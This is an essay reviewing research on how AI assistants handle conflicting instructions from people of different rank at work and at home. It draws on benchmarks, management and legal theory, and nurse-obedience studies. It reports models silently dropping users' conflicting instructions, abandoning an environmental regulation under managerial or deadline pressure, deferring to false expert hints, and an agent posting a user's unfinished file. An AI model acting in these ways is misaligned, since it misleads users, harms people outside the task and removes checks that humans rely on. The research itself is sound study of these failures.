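Muses-Bench defines obeying rank as correct, although Yang and colleagues don't recommend its hierarchy for real assistants. Its answer key follows from the authority levels and the company's stated goals, so a model that sides with the chief executive against the engineer gets the point whether or not the chief executive's decision is good.

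A high score therefore shows that a model can follow a stated hierarchy, but not that the hierarchy is fair or that following it leads to good results. A model with a perfect score would apply the housemate's self-serving heating rule as readily as a fair one.

The scoring also leaves out some reasonable responses. The model has only one turn, so it cannot ask the manager whether she knows about the fault that customers keep reporting. A careful human assistant would probably mention the fault before holding the release, but this would earn no extra credit on Muses-Bench.

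Yang and colleagues asked people whether their scenarios were realistic, and the average plausibility rating was 4.18 out of 5. But the raters saw only access-control and scheduling cases, so their ratings provide little evidence about whether the conflicts between ranks are realistic.

### When the only clue is a job title

In Muses-Bench, the prompt tells the model who has authority. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when the only clue to authority is a phrase such as "CEO requires". It compared the effect of such phrases with the effect of the system message, where operators usually put their instructions.

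The researchers began with 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. They added two conflicting instructions to each task, for example to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. They used six pairs of instructions and prioritized each instruction in a pair once per task, which made 1,200 prompts. Six models followed a single instruction 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it.

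When the system message and the user's message gave conflicting instructions, the models followed only the system message 9.6% to 45.8% of the time on average, depending on the model. Adding that the model must always follow the system instruction helped somewhat, but GPT-4o, the best model on the simple prompts, still did so only 63.8% of the time.

Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to different sources. They paired a chief executive with an intern, the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, and a majority of experts with a minority. The table shows how often models followed the higher-status source, among responses that satisfied exactly one of the two instructions.

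| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every model followed the higher-status source more often than it followed the system message. Geng and colleagues think this is because models learn about chief executives, experts and majorities from the vast amount of text they first train on, but learn about system messages only in later training.

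Geng and colleagues swapped which instruction came from the chief executive and which from the intern, so a model that ignored job titles would side with the chief executive about half the time. GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the chief executive, and Qwen2.5-7B was close to even. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive. Only the preference for majorities was consistent across these models.

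If that preference carries over to real groups, numbers could outweigh rank. An assistant that would side with a manager over one engineer might side with four engineers who want to publish tonight. The preference would also affect the friends planning a trip, since only the fifth friend wants his city. But Geng and colleagues tested claims that most experts agreed, which is different from several people each making the same request.

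### What newer tests show

These results are old for this field. The six models listed in the 2025 version of *Control Illusion* all date from 2024, when developers were only starting to train models to rank the instructions they receive. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed such training and compared existing models to a computer that runs every program, including a stranger's, with full privileges.

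Newer models differ widely in how they treat system messages. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, of eight models, some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and some showed no effect. In Google's Gemma-4 family, the larger models favoured the system message more strongly.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found a similar split among 14 open-weight models. They placed an operator's instruction in the system message and a conflicting instruction later in the conversation. Among responses that followed one of the two instructions, Alibaba's Qwen models obeyed the operator between 6% and 42% of the time, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models did so 63% and 76% of the time. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above users' messages, which may explain the difference, although the two families also differ in other ways.

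Laddha and colleagues also found that the order of conflicting instructions strongly affects which one models follow. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in most tests they favored the later one.

Shared assistants often combine several people's requests in one message, as Yang and colleagues did. If the same pattern holds there, the person listed first has an unintended advantage. An application that sorts names alphabetically would then favour Anna over Zoe. Geng and colleagues found only small order effects in most of their tests, so the size of this advantage probably depends on the model and the wording. An operator can check for it by sending the same requests in both orders.

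A user whose instruction the assistant doesn't follow may never find out that it conflicted with someone else's. Laddha and colleagues searched the responses for words that mentioned or hinted at a conflict, and no model used them in more than 2.92% of cases. If the assistant dropped an engineer's request without mentioning the conflict, the engineer would see a normal, confident reply about Monday's release.

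### Inside the model

Two studies looked for the causes of this behaviour inside Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's small 2024 model. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) expanded Geng and colleagues' set of prompts to 120,000 and recorded the model's internal activity just before it began each response. A simple classifier could predict fairly well from this activity which instruction the model would follow.

The patterns for chief executives, experts and majorities were similar, but the pattern for system messages differed. This suggests that the model did not treat the system message as another form of social authority. Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the response. The system instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.52% of prompts, whereas the majority's contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.01%.

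Zeng then tried to strengthen the system message by adding the difference between the two patterns to the model's activity, but this made the model more obedient to instructions from any source. *How Language Models Choose Sides* used a different adjustment to raise the rate at which the same model followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, but tested it on only four kinds of conflict. Neither method is ready for an assistant that has to distinguish a manager from an engineer.

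### Up to twelve levels of authority

System and user messages give a model only two levels of rank, while a company or a large group chat may have many more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each instruction a number that shows its priority. If two instructions with the same number conflict, the model should follow the later one, as in OpenAI's rule for users.

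Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. About half ask for a short computer program and give conflicting instructions about its style, such as whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The researchers assigned the priorities at random, so a model could not succeed by guessing which instruction sounded more important.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These scores look much worse than those on Muses-Bench, partly because the marking is stricter. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction, and the programming tasks have six on average. A model that got each of six instructions right 87% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.87⁶, or about 43%, of the tasks.

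GPT-5.4 did much better with more reasoning, passing 15.5% of the programming tasks with none and 60.9% with a lot. Laddha and colleagues saw a similar improvement in most Qwen models when they turned reasoning on. However, none of the 14 models they tested followed the order of even two declared levels in 95% of usable responses.

Scores also fell, by as much as 24.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of levels from 6 to 12. But the twelve-level tasks also contained up to 11 conflicts, while the six-level tasks had none, so the conflicts may have caused more of the fall than the levels did. That would be good news for a large firm, where the assistant may know of twelve ranks but rarely has to settle a dispute between more than two.

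How an operator writes the ranks also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared a format in which 1 is the highest priority with one in which larger numbers take priority. The change lowered GPT-5.4's score on the programming tasks by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0. They also moved the priority numbers up or down by as much as three without changing their order. For five of six models, at least 8% of the results changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but an operator would not want the outcome of a dispute to depend on whether the manager is at level 60 or level 62.

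### Expertise and confidence

People also signal status by how they argue. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) replayed debates from a public website to four models, with both opponents in the same conversation. Users whose messages seemed expert won the models' preference in 61.1% of their pairings, compared with 40.9% for users who seemed to know little.

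Favoring participants with more expertise may not be a bias, because the researchers judged expertise by the depth of a person's reasoning, and better reasoning ought to be more convincing. The models' political preferences are harder to defend. The models preferred left-leaning participants in 61.3% of comparisons and right-leaning ones in 32.7%. In a separate test with simulated users, they agreed more with a left-leaning user than with a right-leaning one, even when both defended the same position. Further training on different political texts could largely remove or reverse this tendency.

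Claimed authority can also lead a model to accept a false answer. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models medical questions with wrong hints from people of varying expertise. The models deferred more to people with more authority. A relative who mentions that he is a doctor might therefore get his way about the grandmother's heating even when he is wrong.

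*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), by contrast, reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. Models agreed more often when the opinion began with "I believe" than with "they believe". The studies tested different models and presented the false opinion in different ways, so it remains unclear how much users can sway a model by claiming a job title.

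Repetition and placement may also help a speaker. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models accepted false claims more often when several authorities supported them than when only one did. They also accepted false claims more often when the claims came after the question, even with identical wording.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models favour assertive users, but they did not measure this. Elbouanani and colleagues came closest. They compared emotional appeals, factual arguments and rhetorical questions and found only small differences, but none of these is the same as an angry or insistent tone. A useful test would present the engineer's request once politely and once as a blunt demand, and keep the manager's request unchanged.

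Some researchers have studied status among the models themselves. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that two equally capable models deferred to each other unequally when they were given different status labels, though differences in capability had a larger effect. In the simulated conversations of *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), low-status agents went along with harmful requests more often. Telling an assistant to act as a junior employee could therefore make it less willing to refuse a manager.

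### Age, education and money

Most tests of how personal characteristics affect a model's answers involve one user at a time. Researchers change what the model knows about the user and compare the answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B gave less accurate answers to people whose short biographies mentioned less education or weaker English. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), answers from Llama 3 and Qwen3 varied with the user's identity, particularly age, religion and region.

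Some tests find that models give certain people less help, but *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports that models gave career advice equally often, and at about the same length, across ages, genders and nationalities, with only the tone differing.

These findings give some reason to worry about shared assistants, but they don't show whose instructions an assistant would follow. A model might give a 70-year-old a vaguer answer about pensions and still follow her instructions about the heating as readily as her grandson's. The studies are even weaker evidence about wealth, because stated education is only a rough substitute for it. A model that gives poorer answers to less educated people may not favour whoever pays for the subscription.

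### Homes and ownership

Every scenario in Muses-Bench takes place at work. The simulated staff are between 22 and 65 years old, so they include no children and few older people. No user owns the device, pays the bill or depends on another user for care. The results therefore cannot show whether a model would follow a landlord over a tenant, or a parent over a 15-year-old.

Households are harder to test because they rarely have an agreed ranking to score a model's answers against, but a test can reveal a bias without one. Researchers could give a model the dispute between 18°C and 22°C and state that the first housemate owns the thermostat. They could then make the second housemate the owner and run it again, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the requests. If the temperature moved towards the owner's choice each time, ownership would be affecting the model's decision,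 whatever the right temperature was. The same method could test whether it matters who pays or who is ill.

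## When a manager's instruction should prevail

On Muses-Bench, a model scores points by siding with whoever has more authority, but a real team needs a reason to want that. Organisations give managers authority mainly to settle disputes, to make someone responsible for the result, and to let people work without renegotiating every task. These purposes justify letting the manager decide when the software is released, but they are a much weaker reason to let her read what the engineer has been asking the assistant.

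### What rank does at work

Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, published one of the first general theories of management in 1916. One of his principles was unity of command, which means an employee should receive orders about any action from only one superior. Fayol thought that two people commanding the same worker would undermine each other's authority and cause constant conflict.

A shared assistant breaks this principle as soon as a team installs it. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months, and interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. One interviewee compared the agent to an intern with "nine people on the team telling them what they should be doing". The agent also misunderstood rank, tagging a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs that an executive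 wouldn't be expected to fix.

Robert Kahn and colleagues studied human workers in the intern's position for *Organizational Stress* (1964). In their survey of American workers, nearly half said they were sometimes caught between people who wanted different things from them. The researchers also looked closely at about 50 employees and the colleagues who made demands on them. Employees who faced more conflicting demands were tenser and less satisfied with their jobs, and they trusted and communicated with those colleagues less.

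An assistant may have no equivalent of the stress, but it can show the same poor communication. The models that Laddha and colleagues tested almost never mentioned that two instructions conflicted.

A firm could restore unity of command by letting only the manager instruct the assistant, but then the team would no longer share it. Or the firm could give each kind of decision to one person, as Anthropic's constitution allows. Fayol criticised the American engineer Frederick Taylor for wanting a similar scheme, in which several specialised foremen would supervise each worker. Dividing decisions by subject satisfies Fayol's principle only if two people never have authority over the same action.

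Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, wrote in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide him without judging its merits for himself. He does this only within certain limits, which Simon called the "zone of acceptance". For example, an engineer might write release notes that he considers pointless but refuse to falsify a test result.

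Agreeing in advance to follow a manager's instructions saves a lot of bargaining. In a model that Simon published in 1951, a worker accepts a wage and agrees to do any task from a given set. The employer chooses the task later, when she knows what needs doing. Without such an agreement, they would have to foresee every task or negotiate a new contract for each one.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the closely related idea of a "zone of indifference" to AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety filters and system instructions set the limits of this zone in current systems, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. An assistant may therefore carry out orders that the engineer would have questioned. They want agents to challenge a technically safe request, or ask a person to check it, if its context makes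 it ambiguous.

### Authority that comes from the company

Agency law limits what a superior can order. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The duties it describes show how a trustworthy human assistant should treat rank, though they don't apply directly to an AI assistant because the Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them.

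Under the Restatement, an agent must follow all lawful instructions about its work for the principal, whether they come from the principal or from someone the principal has designated. The agent must also stay within its actual authority, which covers what it reasonably believes the principal wants it to do, based on what the principal has said or done.

In the software team, the principal is the company. The manager is another of the company's agents, and the engineer must follow her instructions because the company has put her in charge of certain matters. If those matters include releases, the assistant should follow her instructions about them. Her job title does not give her authority over another team's budget or the engineer's pension.

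Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. Suppose a company appoints someone as its purchasing manager and privately forbids her to spend more than €10,000. If she orders €15,000 of equipment from a supplier who reasonably believes she is allowed to, the company usually has to pay. The supplier's belief must come from something the company did, such as giving her that job, and not just from her own claim to have the authority.

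The doctrine's requirement about the source of a belief is useful when colleagues instruct the same assistant, although it was not written for that situation. An assistant should trust a role listed in the company's staff directory more than a message that begins "As the release manager, I".

The Restatement also requires agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on information that the principal would want. An assistant that followed this rule would hold the release when the manager told it to, but if it knew that customers kept reporting the fault, it would also tell her.

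The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that people often expect subordinates to question or even override illegal and unethical orders. It argues that developers should build such limits into AI subordinates, but acknowledges that people disagree about what some of the limits should be.

Current models don't reliably respect even legal limits when someone senior wants to save money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend suppliers for a company. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers certified under it cost nearly twice as much as the others. Most models became much less likely to choose a certified supplier when the prompt also included a manager's permission to use any supplier or a board policy that put cost first. In these tests, the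 prompt described the regulation neutrally and did not order the models to obey it, which probably made it easier to ignore. Still, neither a manager nor a board can waive a law on the company's behalf.

### A release date and a private conversation

Suppose the manager tells the assistant to hold the release until Monday, and later that afternoon asks it to show her everything the engineer has asked it privately this month.

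The first instruction concerns the company's product and a decision the company has assigned to the manager. The second concerns the engineer's half-formed ideas, questions he was embarrassed to ask a colleague, and perhaps a draft complaint about her. Managing someone's work doesn't automatically include a right to read all this.

The company may have a legal power to inspect its accounts, for example when it suspects a data leak, but it would normally give that power to particular people, such as security staff, who must follow a procedure. The assistant should therefore refuse the manager's request and tell her whom to ask. She would have a better claim if a written policy let managers read these conversations and the engineer had known this from the start, although privacy law might still restrict what she could see.

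The manager can still find out how the work is going. If she asks whether the engineer has finished the repair, the assistant can check the team's shared bug tracker. It doesn't need to reveal that he spent the morning asking basic questions about the code.

The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied had a strict version of this protection. Its developers kept one-to-one conversations out of the information it could use in group chats. Some users found this too strict because they wanted to tell the agent things privately that would affect what it did for the team, as they might with a human program manager. Others did not trust its discretion and moved sensitive conversations about hiring to places where it could not read them.

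One user had good reason to be wary. He had put an unfinished poster in a team folder and told a colleague he was looking forward to showing it. The agent immediately posted a link to the poster. The agent had permission to open the file, but he had not wanted anyone to see it yet.

An assistant could also report to a manager without being asked. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered a scenario in which an AI rejected a person's instructions and passed information to a superior instead. Twenty participants, or 71%, thought this was bad behaviour. They often objected that the AI had acted without the person's consent or gone beyond what the person had asked. Five had mixed views, generally because they thought the AI was trying to keep people safe. The scenario seemed to take place in a military hierarchy and combined disobedience with reporting, so it isn't clear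 how people would feel about an office assistant that only reported.

### Raz's test of authority

The law can establish whom the company has put in charge, but not why anyone ought to defer to her. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if he would act better on the reasons that already apply to him by following her directives than by relying on his own judgement.

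Raz used the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base her decision on the reasons that already apply to them, such as what each of them promised. Once she has decided, her decision replaces those reasons. If the two people then weighed the reasons again, counting her decision as just one more, they would have gained nothing by asking her.

The team in the release dispute already has reasons to repair the fault, avoid introducing a worse one, and make sure someone can help customers if the new version fails. The manager may know that nobody from customer support is working this weekend, or that a large customer will run its payroll on Saturday. If so, the engineer will probably serve his own aims better by accepting her date.

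A manager's decision about a release date can be useful even if she has no special knowledge. Engineers, sales staff and support staff need to prepare for the same release. If each of them acts on their own guess about the best date, the result may be worse than if they all keep to a mediocre one.

On Raz's account, the assistant should give the manager's instruction precedence in matters where she has legitimate authority. Giving it extra weight would not be enough, because the instructions of four engineers could together outweigh a decision that was supposed to settle the argument. The manager should take the engineers' reasons into account before she decides.

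The manager's request for the private conversations does badly on this test, because it is hard to think of an aim the engineer already has that he would serve better by letting her decide who reads his messages. A security investigator's request might pass if a leak is suspected, because the engineer also has reason to protect the company's customers.

In 2006, Raz emphasised a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. That is plausible for a release date that affects thousands of customers, but much less so for the engineer's lunch, even if the manager knows more about nutrition.

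The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that someone can pass Raz's test without having any right to give orders. A person might save more for retirement by doing whatever a brilliant investor told her to. Ignoring these instructions would be foolish, but it would not violate the investor's rights. Similarly, an experienced engineer might be better than the manager at choosing release dates, and Raz's test would then seem to require the assistant to obey the engineer.

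Raz's defenders can reply that the engineer's judgement is only part of what matters. A directive about a release date helps people largely because others follow it too, and the rest of the company follows the manager. In a workplace, the manager's appointment can also give her the right to issue orders, which Darwall thinks is missing. Raz's test then shows how far people have reason to defer to her.

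This reply is less convincing if the manager repeatedly chooses bad dates. Her colleagues might eventually do better by ignoring her, even though the company has not removed her. But an assistant that sees only the team's messages is poorly placed to judge this. If it quietly stopped following her, it would also hide the problem from the people who could replace her.

### When the engineer knows more

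Suppose the engineer discovers that the fault is deleting customers' records, while the manager thinks it only misplaces a button on the screen. On Raz's account, authority can vary by subject, so the manager may still be the right person to set the date, but she has no authority on what the fault does.

Raz also distinguished between large mistakes and clear ones. If someone adds up thirty numbers, the total could be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. A tiny mistake might be obvious at a glance, such as a whole-number total when exactly one of the numbers has a fraction. Raz did not say whether a clear mistake cancels a directive, but he noted that an exception for clear mistakes would preserve the benefit of having an authority, because people can spot them without reconsidering the whole decision.

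The manager's mistake about the deleted records is clear in this sense because the assistant can check her explanation against the error log without judging whether Monday is the best date overall.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. If a manager with formal authority approves the engineer's proposal because he knows more than she does, she gives him real authority. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) cites Aghion and Tirole's work among theories in which the person who gathers information need not be the person who decides.

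In a simplified version of their model, the manager discovers her best option with probability *E*, and the engineer discovers his with probability *e*. Her best option is worth 1 to her. The engineer's is worth *α*, which is closer to 1 the more their interests agree. If neither of them discovers anything, she gains nothing. Her expected gain is then

E + (1 − E)eα if she has formal authority, and

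eα + (1 − e)E if the engineer has it.

Suppose the manager has a 30% chance of discovering her best option, the engineer has an 80% chance of discovering his, and *α* is 0.9. The manager's expected gain is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.804 if she has formal authority, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 if the engineer has it. She does slightly better by keeping formal authority, even though the engineer is much more likely to discover his best option.

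However, this depends on her hearing his proposal. If the assistant obeys her without telling her what the engineer has found, the second part of the first formula disappears. Her expected gain then falls to 0.3, which means that most of the value of her authority comes from the engineer's information.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation is that people investigate harder when nobody can overrule them. If formal authority raised the engineer's chance of success to 90%, the manager's expected gain would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and she would do better to let him decide. A firm might therefore give an engineer the final say on urgent repairs while the manager keeps control of ordinary releases.

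### Obedience in hospitals

Nurses often have to decide whether to follow an instruction from someone with more authority and training. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would follow a dangerous instruction. A researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, and told each to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label.

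Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes an experiment in which a Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, none of whom had met him, and told them to give a patient a drug. Hospital rules forbade them to give medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Twenty-one of the nurses began to comply, but a hidden observer stopped them before they could give anyone the drug, which was a harmless placebo.

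About half of the nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. In another hospital, the researchers described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would refuse.

Rank and Jacobson obtained a very different result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew. The caller used the name of a real doctor, and the nurses could talk to their colleagues. Only two prepared to give the overdose.

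JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, attributes the lower figure to the opportunity to discuss the order. That may be right, but Rank and Jacobson also changed the drug and the caller, so we cannot tell from their study which change mattered. Both studies were small, and neither measured how often nurses obey reasonable orders.

Having colleagues nearby does not always stop people from following a wrong order. In *Errors During Resuscitation*, Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues (2017) observed 48 teams treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. An actor playing a senior doctor entered and ordered a drug at the wrong dose and by the wrong route. Half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when they challenged the doctor poorly or when he behaved more hierarchically.

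Deference can also help in an emergency. Violato, Witschen and colleagues cite earlier research in which deference let clinicians concentrate on a single task (*A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, 2021). In their own experiment, respiratory therapy and paramedic students assisted an actor who played a senior doctor and kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. The students had practised speaking up about patient safety only two weeks before, and according to Simply Psychology, 38 of the 59 directly challenged the actor.

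These studies concern unsafe orders, so they are not evidence against following a manager's ordinary decision about a date. But they suggest that an assistant should know who is giving an order, have the relevant facts, and be able to consult someone else before it does anything dangerous.

Dr Smith's hurry also has a parallel in tests of AI models. Okamoto and colleagues had simulated employees apply nine types of pressure, and an urgent deadline was the most effective at making models disregard the environmental regulation. Models were better at resisting employees who bluntly claimed the authority to override it. Many models that had recommended an uncertified supplier corrected themselves when someone neutrally asked them to check again. An operator could build in a similar check before the assistant carries out a manager's urgent order to delete or publish something.

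### Hierarchy and team performance

The meta-analysis *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 54 studies of 13,914 teams. Hierarchy had a correlation of −0.08 with performance and −0.11 with viability, a team's ability to keep working together. These results are slight evidence against the idea that a clear ranking helps teams to coordinate, because if it did, teams with steeper hierarchies might be expected to perform better.

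These effects are small. Hierarchy accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in performance and 1.2% of the variation in viability (the squared correlations). Greer and colleagues traced the harm to conditions that make conflict more likely, and did not find the improved coordination that defenders of hierarchy had predicted.

Hierarchy was more harmful in teams whose members had different skills or whose ranking could change. It was more helpful when the task was ambiguous. The researchers originally reported that changes in a team's membership also made hierarchy more harmful, but that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected a coding error.

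The meta-analysis is a reason to be sceptical of an assistant that always favours the manager. A software team combines different skills, and such an assistant would make its hierarchy steeper. If members could change their rank by editing the assistant's settings, they could also fight over those settings.

But the findings are weaker evidence against letting the manager set release dates, because most of the research compared teams with more and less hierarchy and did not test what happens when nobody can settle a particular dispute. A manager's decision may be most useful when the task is ambiguous, such as when it is unclear whether to wait for another test or publish tonight.

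### The missing subordinate

Suppose the manager wants to delete the error logs before an audit. If she tells the engineer to do it, he might refuse, ask for the order in writing, warn the auditors, or delay until she changes her mind. An assistant that defers to her could delete the logs in seconds, and nobody else would need to know.

A serious objection to building deference to rank into an assistant is that it could remove a check on people in authority. They have always depended on subordinates to carry out their orders, and the subordinates' reluctance has limited what they could do. Askell and colleagues raise this concern about seizures of political power, which have historically needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and employees, and they want Claude's refusal to provide a similar check. An office can lose the same check on a smaller scale, against foolish orders as well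 as wicked ones.

Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" to describe a related problem. The gradient is steep when a gap in rank or experience is so large that it disrupts communication, for example because a junior person is afraid to speak. An AI agent may be reluctant to challenge an instruction because its training has made it too agreeable. Replacing a nervous junior engineer with such an assistant would not make the manager any more likely to hear bad news.

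However, an assistant that ignored rank would make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Suppose it published the new version because it found the engineer's arguments more convincing, and the release then destroyed customers' data. The manager could say that she had ordered a delay, while the engineer could say that he had only made a request. Neither person made the final decision, and the company cannot usefully discipline the assistant that made it.

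*From Tool to Agent* (2026) distinguishes between AI assistants, which support a worker's decision, arbiters, which make a decision the worker must then explain, and managers, which direct people's work. If the release assistant chooses between its co-users on the merits of their arguments, it has become an arbiter, even though the company may have installed it only to support their decisions. Qadri and colleagues recommend that organisations explicitly place agents in their hierarchies so that it is clear who is accountable. Some of the people they interviewed resisted taking direction from an agent.

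Clear responsibility may encourage people to object. JoVE describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who refused an order felt more personally responsible than nurses who obeyed. If the manager knows her name will appear beside the decision to delay a repair, she has more reason to listen to the engineer first.

The assistant can follow the manager on release dates and still do some of what a conscientious subordinate would. Before holding the release, it can tell her about the deleted records. If she insists, it can record the engineer's objection alongside her decision and tell him who he can appeal to. It should refuse to delete the logs, because she has no authority to order evidence hidden from auditors.

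A record helps only if someone reads it. The objection is strongest where the assistant has completely replaced the engineer, because no other employee would notice a bad order. For actions that are hard to reverse, the company could require a second person's approval, as many software teams do before changing their code. This would slow urgent repairs, and it would work poorly if the second person feared the manager.

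Requiring someone else's approval would do little to restrain the founder of a small firm. She can dismiss anyone who withholds approval, and no one in the company ranks above her to hear an appeal.

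## What owners and payers may decide

The founder can overrule everyone because she owns the firm. People make similar claims at home, where nobody has a formal rank, and often end arguments with "It's my thermostat" or "I pay for this." These claims justify less than people often think. An owner can usually take her device away, and a payer can usually stop paying, but neither power justifies making somebody else sleep at 18°C.

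### Four roles in one flat

In the rented flat, the landlord owns the device and the mother pays. If the grandson set up the assistant with his own email address, he is the account holder. He, his mother and his grandmother are all occupants, because they live with whatever the assistant does.

Products often combine these roles. *Enabling Multi-User Controls in Smart Home Devices* (2017) pointed out that one family member often buys a device and links it to their own account, even though the whole household uses it. Most devices at the time gave each person either full access or none.

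People may also consider an account theirs when someone else pays for it. Song, You and Lee (2021), in *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!*, interviewed 31 South Koreans who shared streaming accounts. One woman said the account was hers, although she paid for it with her mother's credit card. She had given her mother access in case her mother wanted to watch something.

### How the installer becomes the administrator

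Someone who creates a home in the Google Home app can share it by inviting others as Admins or Members. An Admin can add or remove people and devices, share data with other companies' services, and delete the home from the app. Admins can also see camera recordings and a history of when people were at home. Members can see this history only if an Admin gives them "Activity" access, and they need "Settings" access to change the home's automations.

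Google's introduction of the Member role was an improvement. Before that, anyone invited to share a home could delete it, according to PhoneArena's *This new Google Home feature gives you more control over who gets access*.

Suppose one of two housemates installs the heating and makes the other a Member without Settings access. He can turn the heating up for the evening, but he can't change the schedule that turns it down at ten. She could make him an Admin too, but then each could remove the other, and whoever acted first in a quarrel would have the advantage.

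Access to a device can depend more on who set it up than on who bought it. When someone leaves a home in the app, the others lose access to any thermostats, locks, alarms and cameras that person set up. If the grandson moved out and left the home in the app, his mother could lose remote control of the landlord's thermostat.

One person's choice can also replace the assistant that everyone in a home uses. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* says that opting in to Gemini for Home, the company's newer AI assistant, applies to every eligible device in the home, including any added later. A grandmother who had learned the old assistant's commands would have to get used to the new one.

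It isn't always obvious who pays for such an assistant. The basic version of Gemini for Home comes with the device at no extra cost, according to Google's *Try the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (2026), so whoever bought the device has in a sense paid for the assistant. When Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it included the assistant in Prime membership and priced it at $19.99 a month for everyone else. So someone who joined Prime for free delivery may be paying for her household's assistant without having thought about it.

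### How households share control

People seem to want couples to share control more equally than many early devices allowed. For *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, He, Golla and colleagues (2018) surveyed 425 people in the United States. Each participant considered one of 22 device functions, such as playing music or deleting a lock's records, and said whether each of six kinds of people should always, sometimes or never be able to use it.

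On average, 93.5% would always give their spouse access, often because they thought spouses should be equal. For administrative functions, such as adding users, the figure was 89.7% for a spouse and 39.7% for a 16-year-old child. It was below 20% for everyone else.

Participants were also much more willing to let others play music through a voice assistant than order things with it. Almost 79% said only their spouse should always be able to make purchases, but 84% would let other people do so with the homeowner's explicit permission. Only about 19 people answered for each function, so these percentages are rough. The survey also asked people to imagine granting access rather than needing it, and it included no housemates, tenants or landlords.

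The person who installs smart home devices often has more control than a spouse might expect. Geeng and Roesner (2019), in *Who's In Control?*, found that the more technically skilled people in a home could use more of the smart home's functions, knew more about what the devices and other people were doing, and could restrict others' use. Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, called the people who configure a smart home "pilot users" and the people who live with the results "passenger users".

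Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested whether better controls would help. They built an app that let households restrict who could use each device and from where. People without permission could request it through the app, and notifications showed who had changed what. Nineteen participants in seven Seattle-area households used the app for about a month.

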